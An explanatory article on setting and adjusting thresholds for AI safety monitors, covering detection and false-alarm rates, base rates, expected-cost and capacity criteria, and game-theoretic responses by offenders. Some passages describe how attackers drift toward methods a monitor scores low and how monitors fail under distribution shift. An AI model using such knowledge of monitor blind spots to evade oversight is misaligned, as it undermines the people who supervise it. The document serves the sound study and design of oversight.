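# Choosing and moving the decision thresholds of AI safety monitors

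## Monitors, scores and thresholds

An AI safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions for signs of danger, and raises a flag whenever a score passes a chosen level, called the threshold. Developers rely on monitors because language models now work as agents that run commands, edit files, send messages and browse the web over long tasks, producing far more activity than people can read. No monitor separates dangerous from harmless activity perfectly, so wherever the threshold is set, some dangerous cases are likely to score below it and some harmless ones above it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous cases through but interrupts more harmless work, and raising it does the reverse.

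### What a monitor reads and what a flag sets off

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor for agents by three components: the part of the record it receives, the points at which it checks, and the function that turns this input into a suspicion score. In the paper's experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10 and averages several readings by a language model. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the model starts to write to predict whether the coming message will leak a secret. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes classifiers that check every request along with everything else the model reads, including saved memory, search results and files, so text that the user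 never typed can trigger a flag.

The operator decides what happens when a monitor raises a flag. The mildest response is human review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied approval gates for coding agents, where actions that score below the threshold run at once and all others wait for a person's approval. Under Anthropic's rules, a flag on certain offensive cybersecurity requests sends the request to a less capable model, while a flag on an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning blocks the request. A flag can also halt the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which a top-priority alert pages staff, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A thousand false alarms could therefore mean a thousand short reviews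 or a thousand interrupted jobs, depending on the response the operator has chosen.

A monitor may score a single action, a message or a whole session, and error rates measured on one of these units do not carry over to another. Raghav set a threshold that flagged 5% of benign model calls in development. On new episodes with one of the two models tested, it caught 82% of the calls that leaked. That looks usable if a flag sends one call to review. But if errors were independent, a harmless episode of 20 calls would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Raghav found that halting an agent on any alarm would stop most benign episodes.

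### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A case is either dangerous or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. A flag on a dangerous case is a catch (a true positive), and a flag on a harmless case is a false alarm (a false positive). A dangerous case that passes is a miss (a false negative), and a harmless case that passes is a true negative, which is the outcome nearly all the time.

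Four rates follow from these counts:

- The **detection rate** is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags. Medicine calls it sensitivity and machine learning calls it recall. Some authors report the remainder instead: *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
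- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous.

The detection rate concerns only dangerous cases and the false positive rate only harmless ones, so neither depends on how common danger is. Precision does. Writing π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

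When π is very small, the harmless cases outnumber the dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny F swamps the numerator.

Each threshold produces one pair of D and F, called an operating point. Plotting D against F for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal detection). At a very high threshold, the monitor flags nothing and the operating point is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right, reaching the top right corner when the monitor flags everything.

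### A monitor with three operating points

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The company has one monitor and is considering three thresholds. With the strict threshold, the monitor flags only actions with very high scores. The loose threshold is much lower, and the middle one lies between them.

| Operating point | Detection rate | False positive rate | Caught per day | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Precision | Accuracy |
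|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 3 | about 100 | 6.5% | 99.99% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 2 | about 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.90% |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 99.00% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches one more dangerous action a day and adds 900 false alarms. Moving from middle to loose catches one more and adds 9,000 false alarms. Even at the strict setting, about 14 of every 15 flags are false. If the company wanted half its flags to be real while still catching seven dangerous actions a day, it could have only seven false alarms a day. That is a false positive rate of 0.0007%, a fourteenth of the strict setting's rate.

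*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a nearly identical example from computer security, in which a small installation logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and 20 of them come from intrusions. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 0.001%, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. With 70% detection and the same false positive rate, about 58% would be. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, only around 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does, and expected staff to stop responding to alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low. He based that expectation on research in process and plant control, because nobody had yet tested it with security staff.

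### Why one summary figure cannot pick the threshold

The strict setting has the highest accuracy in the table, where accuracy is the share of all cases that the monitor gets right. A monitor that never flags anything has even higher accuracy, 99.999%, because it makes only 10 mistakes a day. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make this objection to its use in medicine. They add that accuracy describes one operating point at one base rate, so comparing accuracies from samples with different base rates generally means little.

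Researchers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) instead. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC summarises the whole curve, and the strict, middle and loose thresholds all lie on the same curve, they share a single AUC, which therefore cannot show which one to use.

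AUC is also a poor guide to whether a monitor has any good operating point when danger is rare. All three settings in the example have false positive rates of 1% or less, a range that takes up a hundredth of the plot's width. A monitor that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and everything after that, would have an AUC of 0.99 but would be useless at the strict and middle settings.

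In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors to spot sessions in which an attacker had taken over an agent. A logistic regression on the agent's tool use and behaviour had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had a higher AUC, 0.936, and far fewer false alarms, but at its own threshold, chosen by the same rule, it caught 68% of attacks, compared with the regression's 77%. A security team's choice between the two should depend on how much harm a missed attack would do.

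Published precision figures need similar care because precision depends on the base rate. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting detection at a capped false positive rate, which does not depend on the base rate. But their cap is 10%, which would permit 100,000 false alarms on a million harmless cases a day.

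### Three changes that look alike

A company that announces fewer false alarms may have done any of three quite different things.

It may have moved the threshold, which leaves the monitor and its scores unchanged and moves the operating point along the existing ROC curve. Reducing false alarms this way either leaves the number of catches the same or lowers it. In the example, going from the middle threshold to the strict one removes 900 false alarms a day and loses one catch.

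It may have built a better monitor, usually by retraining the old one, which produces a new curve. A retrained monitor might detect 80% of dangerous actions at a false positive rate of 0.01%, matching the old middle setting's detection rate and the old strict setting's false positive rate. Retraining also generally requires choosing a new threshold, because a score of 7 from the new monitor may not mean the same thing as a 7 from the old one.

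It may instead have redefined what counts as dangerous. This is the easiest change to confuse with a moved threshold, because a definition often contains a cut-off of its own, such as how much detail about a pathogen makes an answer hazardous. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats a change in such a cut-off as concept shift. The cases stay the same, but some change class, which alters the share of positive cases and the make-up of both classes. Suppose the example company decides that reading a stored password without need is now dangerous, that 400 actions a day fit this description, and that the middle setting was already flagging 200 of them, which had counted as false alarms. Precision then rises from 0.8% to about 21% and the detection rate falls from 80% to about 51%, although the monitor still flags the same 1,008 actions.

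Reasonable people will draw that line in different places. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, each with a different attitude to risk, and label the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 as safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for human ones, and Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge, but the gap suggests how much a measured detection rate can depend on who wrote the labels.

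An outsider can distinguish a changed cut-off from retraining or redefinition by using a fixed sample of cases stored with their old scores and labels. If only the cut-off has changed, the scores and labels in the sample still hold. Retraining changes the scores, and redefinition changes the labels. Without such a sample, the effects are hard to separate. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model after the company had rewritten the classifier's rules, retrained it and let more benign requests through. That figure does not measure the effect of moving a threshold alone.

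### What can change around a fixed threshold

A threshold can also become wrong while nobody touches it, because four things around it can change.

The base rate can also change. Attackers may discover a new method, or a model may start to misbehave more often. Statisticians call this label shift if only the mix of dangerous and harmless cases changes and each group keeps its own distribution of scores, the definition used in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020). Label shift changes precision but leaves the ROC curve and the operating point the same. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that the logistic regression that reached a precision of 0.076 with attacks in 2% of sessions would reach 0.004 with attacks in 0.1% of them. A surge in attacks raises precision, but it also raises the number of misses.

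Errors can become more or less serious even when the traffic stays the same. A miss becomes more serious when the monitored model becomes able to help with a weapon, or when its agents gain access to a payment system. A false alarm becomes more serious when the operator replaces human review with an automatic halt, or when hospitals start to rely on the service.

Review capacity depends on staff and hours. If a flag takes five minutes to check, the strict setting's 107 daily flags need about nine hours of work, the middle setting's need 84 hours, and the loose setting's need 834 hours, or more than a hundred people on eight-hour shifts. A team that loses half its reviewers may no longer be able to use a threshold that suited it the month before, even though the monitor's performance hasn't changed.

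Score distributions can also drift, and AUC hides this change more completely than any other. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ROC curve identical. If every score rises by two points, the monitor ranks cases as well as before, but the old threshold flags many more of them. Something similar happened in Abbasi and colleagues' tests. One of their detectors, which reads a numerical summary of each step, flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in the setting it was trained for. On web tasks with tools it had not been trained on, it still ranked sessions well, with an AUC of 0.904, but the unchanged threshold flagged 10.6% of the harmless ones. On banking tasks, the detection rate instead fell from about 80% to 34.5%. Harmless traffic can also become harder to judge without any new tools. The same logistic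 regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of those that the benchmark's designers had built as difficult negatives, so an influx of unusual but legitimate work would increase its false alarms.

Operators can find it hard to distinguish these causes. If the middle setting's flags rise from about 1,000 a day to 1,500, the increase could come from about 625 more dangerous actions a day or from a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%.

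## What decision theory says about moving a threshold

Decision theory has three common criteria for choosing a monitor's operating point. The expected-cost criterion selects the point with the lowest average cost of errors. The Neyman-Pearson criterion selects the point with the highest detection rate within a fixed limit on the false positive rate, and the capacity criterion selects the point with the highest detection rate that doesn't produce more alerts than reviewers can handle. When dangerous actions become more common, these criteria can lead to different choices for the same monitor.

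### Minimising expected cost

Let C_FN be the cost of missing a dangerous action and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that, given everything the monitor has observed, an action has probability p of being dangerous. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

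p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any action with more than a 1/501 (about 0.2%) chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.7% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

The costs need not be in money, because only their ratio affects the cut-off, but each must be measured relative to the correct decision. C_FN is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a catch, and C_FP is the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of letting the harmless action through. Elkan finds an error of this kind in the cost table of a well-known data set on German loans. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, but the bank's cash flow is the same in both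 cases because neither customer receives a loan. A company makes a similar mistake if it counts reviewers' time as a cost of false flags but not of correct ones.

This cut-off applies to probabilities, and many monitors don't produce them. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 0.2% of the actions rated at 0.2% really are dangerous. A suspicion score of 7 out of 10 may rank an action correctly without meaning a 70% chance of danger. An operator with uncalibrated scores can instead try many thresholds on a labelled sample and add up the cost of the errors at each, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes as thresholding. With π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate, the quantity to minimise is:

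cost per action = π(1 − D)C_FN + (1 − π)F × C_FP

### The likelihood ratio and the slope of the ROC curve

The same rule can be written in terms of the raw score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often that score occurs among dangerous actions than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is dangerous equal the odds before anyone looked at the score, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The probability cut-off above is equivalent to odds of C_FP/C_FN, so the operator should flag when:

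likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FP/C_FN)

The right-hand side also identifies a point on the ROC curve. As the threshold falls, D and F both rise, and the rise in D divided by the rise in F is the slope of the curve. This slope equals the likelihood ratio of the scores newly above the threshold. The operator should keep lowering the threshold while the slope is greater than the right-hand side and stop where the two are equal. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett draw parallel lines across the plot whose slope is the right-hand side, each joining operating points with the same expected cost.

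In the running example, the company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, the critical slope is 99,999/500, or about 200. Going from no flags to the strict setting has a slope of 7,000, far above the critical slope, so it is worthwhile. Going from strict to middle has a slope of 111, and from middle to loose 11. Both are below the critical slope, so the company should stay at the strict setting.

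*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to whole models, to calculate how much testing should precede a release. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is safe. The regulator then needs clean test results that are 100 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. That takes at least 915 tests if the harm rate in question is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

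### A ceiling on false alarms

An operator who can't say how to weigh missed detections against false positives, or who doesn't know the base rate, can set a maximum false positive rate and detect as much as possible within it. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that ranking cases by likelihood ratio is the best way to do this. Suppose a rule flags every case with a likelihood ratio above some value k, and its false positive rate is exactly the maximum allowed. Another rule with the same false positive rate has to drop some of those cases and add others, and the two groups must contain equal shares of the harmless cases. Every dropped case has a likelihood ratio above k and every added case has a ratio of k or less, so the second rule loses at least as much detection as it gains.

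Neither D nor F depends on the base rate, so the best threshold is the same whether dangerous actions are common or rare. With a ceiling of 0.1%, the example company uses the middle setting both on a day with 10 dangerous actions and on one with 10,000.

Harmless traffic is plentiful, so the company can check that it is staying under the ceiling. The ceiling also lets the company promise users that the monitor will interrupt no more than about one harmless action in 1,000. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) focuses on a stricter measure, the chance that a monitor ever raises an alarm during a safe sequence.

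The proof assumes that dangerous cases have a single known distribution. Neyman and Pearson showed that when there are several alternatives, the best rule against one may not be the best against another. A company whose monitor looks for both data theft and sabotage may face this problem, since a single score can't always rank both kinds of case as well as possible.

### A limit on reviews

The capacity criterion begins with the number of cases that staff can handle. Provost and Fawcett call this workforce utilisation. With N actions a day and room for K reviews, the operator maximises D subject to:

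N(πD + (1 − π)F) ≤ K

The limit is on the number of flags, so whether a team reaches it depends on the volume of traffic as well as on the monitor. At the strict setting, the example company has 107 flags a day. If its traffic grew fivefold and the same share of it were dangerous, the company would have 535, and a team able to handle 500 would need a higher threshold, even though the base rate and the seriousness of an error had not changed. Provost and Fawcett say that hiring is usually not a short-term solution, and clinics short of capacity have had to make this kind of adjustment.

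A threshold can account for both expected loss and limited capacity. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) starts from the threshold that minimizes expected loss and adapts it to a resource limit. If that threshold produces fewer flags than the limit allows, the limit has no effect, and staff should not lower the threshold just to use spare capacity.

### A surge from 10 dangerous actions to 100

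Suppose dangerous actions rise from 10 to 100 a day while total traffic stays at 1,000,000. The detection and false positive rates at each setting stay the same, and a miss is still as bad as 500 false alarms. The losses below are in units of one false alarm.

| Operating point | False alarms per day | Missed per day, before and after | Cost before | Cost after | Flags per day, before and after |
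|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | about 100 | 3, then 30 | 1,600 | 15,100 | 107, then 170 |
| Middle | about 1,000 | 2, then 20 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 1,008, then 1,080 |
| Loose | about 10,000 | 1, then 10 | 10,500 | 15,000 | 10,009, then 10,089 |

Before the surge, the strict setting has the lowest expected cost, because its three misses cost 1,500 and its false alarms cost 100. After the surge, it has 30 misses, which cost 15,000. The middle setting avoids ten of those misses, which saves 5,000, and adds only 900 false alarms. Under the expected-cost criterion, the company should move from the strict setting to the middle one.

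If the company caps false positives at 0.1%, it uses the middle setting both before and during the surge. If it is instead limited to 500 reviews a day, it uses the strict setting throughout, because the middle setting produces more than 1,000 flags a day with or without the surge.

If the company can mix thresholds, its limited review capacity would lead it to monitor slightly less closely when danger increases. Provost and Fawcett prove that an operator can reach any point on the straight line between two operating points by choosing between them at random for each case. To use all 500 reviews before the surge, the company could apply the middle threshold to about 44% of actions and the strict one to the rest, catching 74.4% of dangerous actions. After the surge, reviewers would have more correctly flagged actions to check, so the company could apply the middle threshold to only 36% of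 actions, and the detection rate would fall to 73.6%.

The three criteria give different answers because each holds a different thing constant. Expected cost keeps the exchange rate between misses and false alarms constant, so the company interrupts more harmless work when each interruption prevents more harm. The ceiling keeps the burden on harmless users constant. The review limit keeps the workload within what staff can do, but results in ten more misses a day than the middle setting. Moving to the middle setting would reduce expected cost by the equivalent of 4,100 false alarms a day, so the calculation is best read as a case for more reviewers. At five minutes a flag, the team would need 90 hours of review a day instead of the 42 that its limit allows. If the company lowered the threshold without adding reviewers, more than half of the flags would wait unread, and it would not achieve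 the 80% detection rate in practice.

The company can choose between these settings without knowing the base rate exactly. At the assumed prices, moving from strict to middle is worthwhile above about 18 dangerous actions a day, and moving from middle to loose is worthwhile above about 180. The daily number of dangerous actions is hard to estimate because nobody sees most of the misses, but an estimate of "between 50 and 150" would be enough to choose the middle setting.

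A change in costs can have the same effect as a surge. If dangerous actions stayed at 10 a day but each miss became as bad as 5,000 false alarms, the total costs of the three settings would again be about 15,100, 11,000 and 15,000. The odds of danger and the cost ratio affect the best threshold only through their product, so a tenfold rise in either one moves the threshold to the same place.

### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

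If the monitor produces calibrated probabilities, the surge makes them out of date. They describe a world in which one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and now one in 10,000 is. The correction is simple in terms of odds. Writing π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

This is the two-class form of a formula in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. Elkan proves an equivalent result. The likelihood ratio cancels because it is the same before and after the prior changes.

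Before the surge, the band of scores between the middle and strict thresholds contained 1 dangerous action and 900 harmless ones. An action in this band had a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 0.2% cut-off, so the company was right to let the band pass. After the surge, the band contains 10 dangerous actions and about 900 harmless ones. The odds that an action in it is dangerous have risen tenfold, from 1:900 to 1:90, and the probability is now 1.1%, so the company should flag the whole band. In the next band down, between the loose and middle thresholds, the probability rises from 0.011% to 0.11%, which is still below the cut-off.

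The probability cut-off stayed at 0.2% because it depends only on the costs. The cut-off on the raw score fell from strict to middle because lower scores now correspond to probabilities above 0.2%. Both describe the same policy, so whether the threshold should move depends on whether it applies to an updated probability or to a score. If the company can't update its probabilities, it can get the same result by lowering the cut-off on the old ones from about 0.2% to about 0.02%, but doing both would count the surge twice.

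A rise in the cost of a miss works the other way round. The probabilities remain correct, and the cut-off itself has to fall.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. Correcting its outputs with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. This confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but 10% is far more common than one in 100,000. At that lower base rate, a small absolute error in the estimated rate can change the odds many times over.

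### When the attacks change as well as multiply

The correction assumes label shift, so the additional dangerous actions must have the same distribution of scores as the old ones. Elkan states this condition, as do Saerens and colleagues. It is plausible for a disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms, but much less plausible for attackers, who look for methods that the monitor scores low and repeat whatever worked.

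Suppose the 90 additional actions in the surge example all come from a new method that no threshold in use catches. The costs are then 46,600 at strict, 47,000 at middle and 55,500 at loose. Strict has the lowest cost, as it did before the surge. A lower threshold adds false alarms and catches almost nothing new, so the company needs a better monitor.

Suppose instead that the new method produces scores just above the loose threshold, so that the strict setting catches 9 of the 90, the middle 18 and the loose 81. The costs become 42,100, 38,000 and 15,000, and the company should choose the loose setting. The base rate rises tenfold in both versions, but the best setting is strict in the first and loose in the second.

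*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that base-rate corrections may fail in such cases. It proposes a partial remedy that treats each class as a mixture of subclasses and assumes that only the proportions of the subclasses change. For a monitor, the subclasses could be known methods of attack. The remedy would then handle a surge in an old method that the monitor detects poorly, but not an entirely new method, because it would have no subclass.

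### Unknown base rates and unknown costs

Purdue University's *Session 19*, a lecture on radar detection, names two basic problems with the expected-cost approach: how to find reasonable losses and how to find the prior probabilities. The classical answer to the second is the minimax criterion, which selects the threshold with the lowest expected cost under the worst possible base rate. As *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) explains, this leads to an "equalizer" rule, under which the expected cost is the same whichever class a case belongs to:

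(1 − D)C_FN = F × C_FP

An operator who satisfies this equation is guaranteed the same average cost whatever the base rate turns out to be. For rare dangers, the guarantee requires too many false alarms. In the example, the loose setting gives a left-hand side of 50 and a right-hand side of 0.01, in units of the cost of one false alarm. The company could make the two sides equal by mixing the loose setting with one that flags everything, but it would then flag about 98% of harmless actions. The mix has to flag this many because the guarantee covers the worst possible base rate, which is about 1.9% in this example, the rate at which the loose setting and flagging everything have the same average cost. At that rate there would be about 19,000 dangerous actions a day instead of 10.

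Minimax is more useful with a realistic range. If the company is confident that there are between 10 and 100 dangerous actions a day, the worst case for every setting is 100, and the middle setting has the lowest cost there. Comparing regrets also favors the middle setting. The strict setting costs 4,100 more than the best choice if there are 100 dangerous actions, while the middle setting costs 400 more if there are 10.

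*When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* finds the same asymmetry in a more general model. It uses two bell-shaped distributions of warning signals, one for days when the disaster is coming and one for all other days, and supposes that someone misjudges the odds of disaster by a factor of 20. Underestimating the odds can do far more harm than overestimating them, especially when the event is very unlikely and very bad. The result depends on the chosen distributions, but it arises because unneeded precautions do limited harm, while the harm from an unprevented disaster may have no such limit.

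The same method works well when costs are uncertain. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five harmless cases for each dangerous one, where a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The critical slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and one of their classifiers is best over that whole range, so there is no need to estimate the costs more precisely. If the slope could lie anywhere from 1/2 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best, and the costs are worth estimating more carefully. *Technical Note* (2011) describes another approach, which is to plot the cost of each threshold against the assumed operating conditions. Each threshold gives a straight line, and the lowest line at each point shows which threshold to use.

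In the running example, strict is the best setting on a normal day if one miss is as bad as 14 to 900 false alarms. Managers who disagree over whether the figure is 100 or 800 can therefore agree on the threshold. If one of them says 500 and another 2,000, their disagreement affects the choice because 2,000 is outside that range.

### Offenders who respond to the threshold

The threshold may influence the base rate, because people who misuse a system can learn which attempts succeed and change what they do. The analysis so far has treated the base rate as independent of the threshold. Game theorists study this interaction with inspection games, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir) traces from arms control in the 1960s to accounting and environmental surveillance.

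van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, describe a simple version. A firm pays a worker a wage w unless it catches the worker shirking. Working costs the worker g in effort, and inspecting costs the firm h. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm always inspects, the worker works, and then inspection is a waste of money. If the firm never inspects, the worker shirks. In equilibrium, the firm inspects with probability g/w and the worker shirks with probability h/w, so that neither can gain by changing. With a wage of 100, an effort cost of 20 and an inspection cost of 5, the firm inspects 20% of the time and the worker shirks 5% of the time. If the effort cost doubles, the firm inspects twice as often and the shirking rate doesn't change at all. A firm that estimated the shirking rate from past records and treated it as fixed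 would misunderstand where it came from.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, adds false alarms. A state has signed an arms control treaty, and an inspector decides whether to verify that it is complying. When the penalties are large enough for the game to have a mixed equilibrium, the odds that the state violates the treaty are:

(C_FP/C_FN) × (F/D)

Here C_FP is the inspector's loss from a false alarm, and C_FN is how much worse an undetected violation is for the inspector than a detected one. The error rates now help determine how often violations occur. When F is high relative to D, verification is less attractive to the inspector, and the state can exploit that reluctance. If C_FP and C_FN stay fixed, these odds are almost nine times as high at the example monitor's middle setting as at its strict one.

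The conclusion changes if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces the threshold in advance. The state then compares what it would gain from an undetected violation, d, with what it would lose from a detected one, b. Ignoring the small cost of false alarms to the state, compliance is better whenever the detection rate D is greater than d/(b + d). If the state would gain 3 from an undetected violation and lose 1 from a detected one, D must exceed 75% to deter it. The middle setting, which detects 80% of violations, is therefore enough, but the strict setting, which detects 70%, is not.

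This misleads a company that applies the expected-cost criterion using last month's base rate. The company moves to the middle setting during a surge, offenders give up, and the base rate falls. The strict setting now has the lower expected cost, so the company moves back and the offenders return. The low base rate was no reason to abandon the middle setting, because that setting had caused it.

In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) compared decision theory with game theory for configuring security software against strategic hackers. Firms usually had lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often set the detector too strictly or too loosely. They acknowledged as a serious difficulty that game theory requires the hackers' own gains and losses, which are harder to estimate than the probability of an attack. Their later *Configuration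 of Detection Software* extended the comparison to fraud.

van Binsbergen and Marx replied that ordinary decision analysis can cope if the analyst includes the offender's response in it. They reworked the fraud case, in which a firm first chooses a point on its detector's ROC curve and a user then decides whether to commit fraud. In equilibrium the user is indifferent between fraud and honesty, and commits no fraud. Their reply is convincing for this kind of problem, where the firm moves first and the offender can observe its choice. It does nothing to solve the problem of finding out what offenders want.

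Deterrence also needs a penalty. Someone with a disposable account loses almost nothing when a company closes it, so b is close to zero, d/(b + d) is close to 1, and only near-perfect detection would deter them. The monitor can still block their attempts, but they may keep trying.

The best threshold can move in an unexpected direction. *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond* (Liu 2018) describes an inspector who judges evidence that the inspected person may have tried to conceal. If the inspector comes to care more about convicting the guilty, the equilibrium standard may be more lenient, with more acquittals of both guilty and innocent people.

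### Harms without a price

One objection to the expected-cost criterion concerns missed actions that could contribute to a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid. Nobody has a credible estimate of what such events would cost, and a very large estimate makes the calculation useless. On a normal day in the example, going from the loose setting to flagging everything would catch one more dangerous action and add about 990,000 false alarms. If each false alarm takes $5 of a reviewer's time, the company should flag everything as soon as a miss costs more than about $5 million. Any plausible figure for a pandemic is far above that, so the criterion would seem to require reviewing every action or closing the service.

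C_FN is the average harm from a missed action, and most misses do not end in catastrophe. A single request for hazardous information may have a tiny chance of contributing to an attack. Multiplying that chance by the harm from the attack gives a finite expected harm, although the estimate may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The company could also set a much lower threshold for the worst cases, such as pathogens, than for petty fraud. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a different threshold for each record when the losses from errors differ, and Elkan makes the loss from an approved fraudulent payment depend on the size of the payment.

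The more general reply is that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid having one. Each operating point is cheapest only within a certain range of cost ratios, which follows from the slopes of the ROC curve on either side of it. For the three settings in the example, these are the ranges of what a miss must be worth, in false alarms:

| Operating point | With 10 dangerous actions a day | With 100 dangerous actions a day |
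|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14 to 900 | 1.4 to 90 |
| Middle | 900 to 9,000 | 90 to 900 |
| Loose | 9,000 to 990,000 | 900 to 99,000 |

A company that keeps the middle setting through the surge because of its 0.1% ceiling is acting as if a miss were at least as bad as 900 false alarms beforehand and no worse than 900 afterwards. Both can be true only if a miss is exactly as bad as 900 false alarms. If its managers believe a miss is far worse than that, the table gives them a reason to revisit the ceiling.

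However, the reply shows what the choice implies only if the company was minimising expected cost, and it may have had other reasons. A team may stay at strict because it has only enough staff for 500 reviews, in which case the choice reflects its budget and perhaps not how its members value a missed attack. Another team may think it owes harmless users a limit on interruptions, whatever the total benefit. Any error in the estimated base rate also carries over to the ranges. If there are 100 dangerous actions a day and the company believes there are 10, it will read the wrong column.

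Setting a cap on risk instead of assigning values to outcomes doesn't remove the need to weigh harms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an AI system's prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by more than a set amount. The paper treats the definition of harm as a normative decision for people to make, and says the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding an answer carries its own risks. For example, if a hospital could lose access to a model during an emergency, choosing a cap means weighing the possible harm from releasing an answer against the possible harm from withholding it.

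Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that mathematics could show how to control the two kinds of error, but that the investigator had to choose the balance between them. They recalled an old problem of Laplace's, about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, and observed that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are.

Comparing two monitors' thresholds can show that they are badly set, even when nobody agrees how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more dangerous action. Suppose a company runs two monitors for equally serious dangers. Lowering the first monitor's threshold slightly would catch one more dangerous action for every 90 additional false alarms, while raising the second's slightly would remove 9,000 false alarms for every catch lost. By doing both, the company could catch more dangerous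 actions with fewer false alarms.

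## Estimating base rates and missed cases from monitored traffic

To choose between its three thresholds, the company in the running example needs only a rough estimate of how many dangerous actions its agents take. But it can directly count only flags. At the middle setting, 1,000 of its 1,008 daily flags are false, so the number of flags depends mostly on harmless traffic.

### Why flags can rise when danger does not

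An increase in dangerous actions from 10 to 100 a day adds 72 daily flags at the middle setting, while a 10% increase in ordinary traffic adds about 100. Dividing flags by the number of actions removes the effect of traffic volume, but the flag rate can still rise when dangerous actions haven't increased. For example, if a new coding tool accounts for 2% of actions and the monitor flags 0.5% of its harmless actions instead of the usual 0.1%, that adds 80 flags a day, slightly more than the increase in dangerous actions does.

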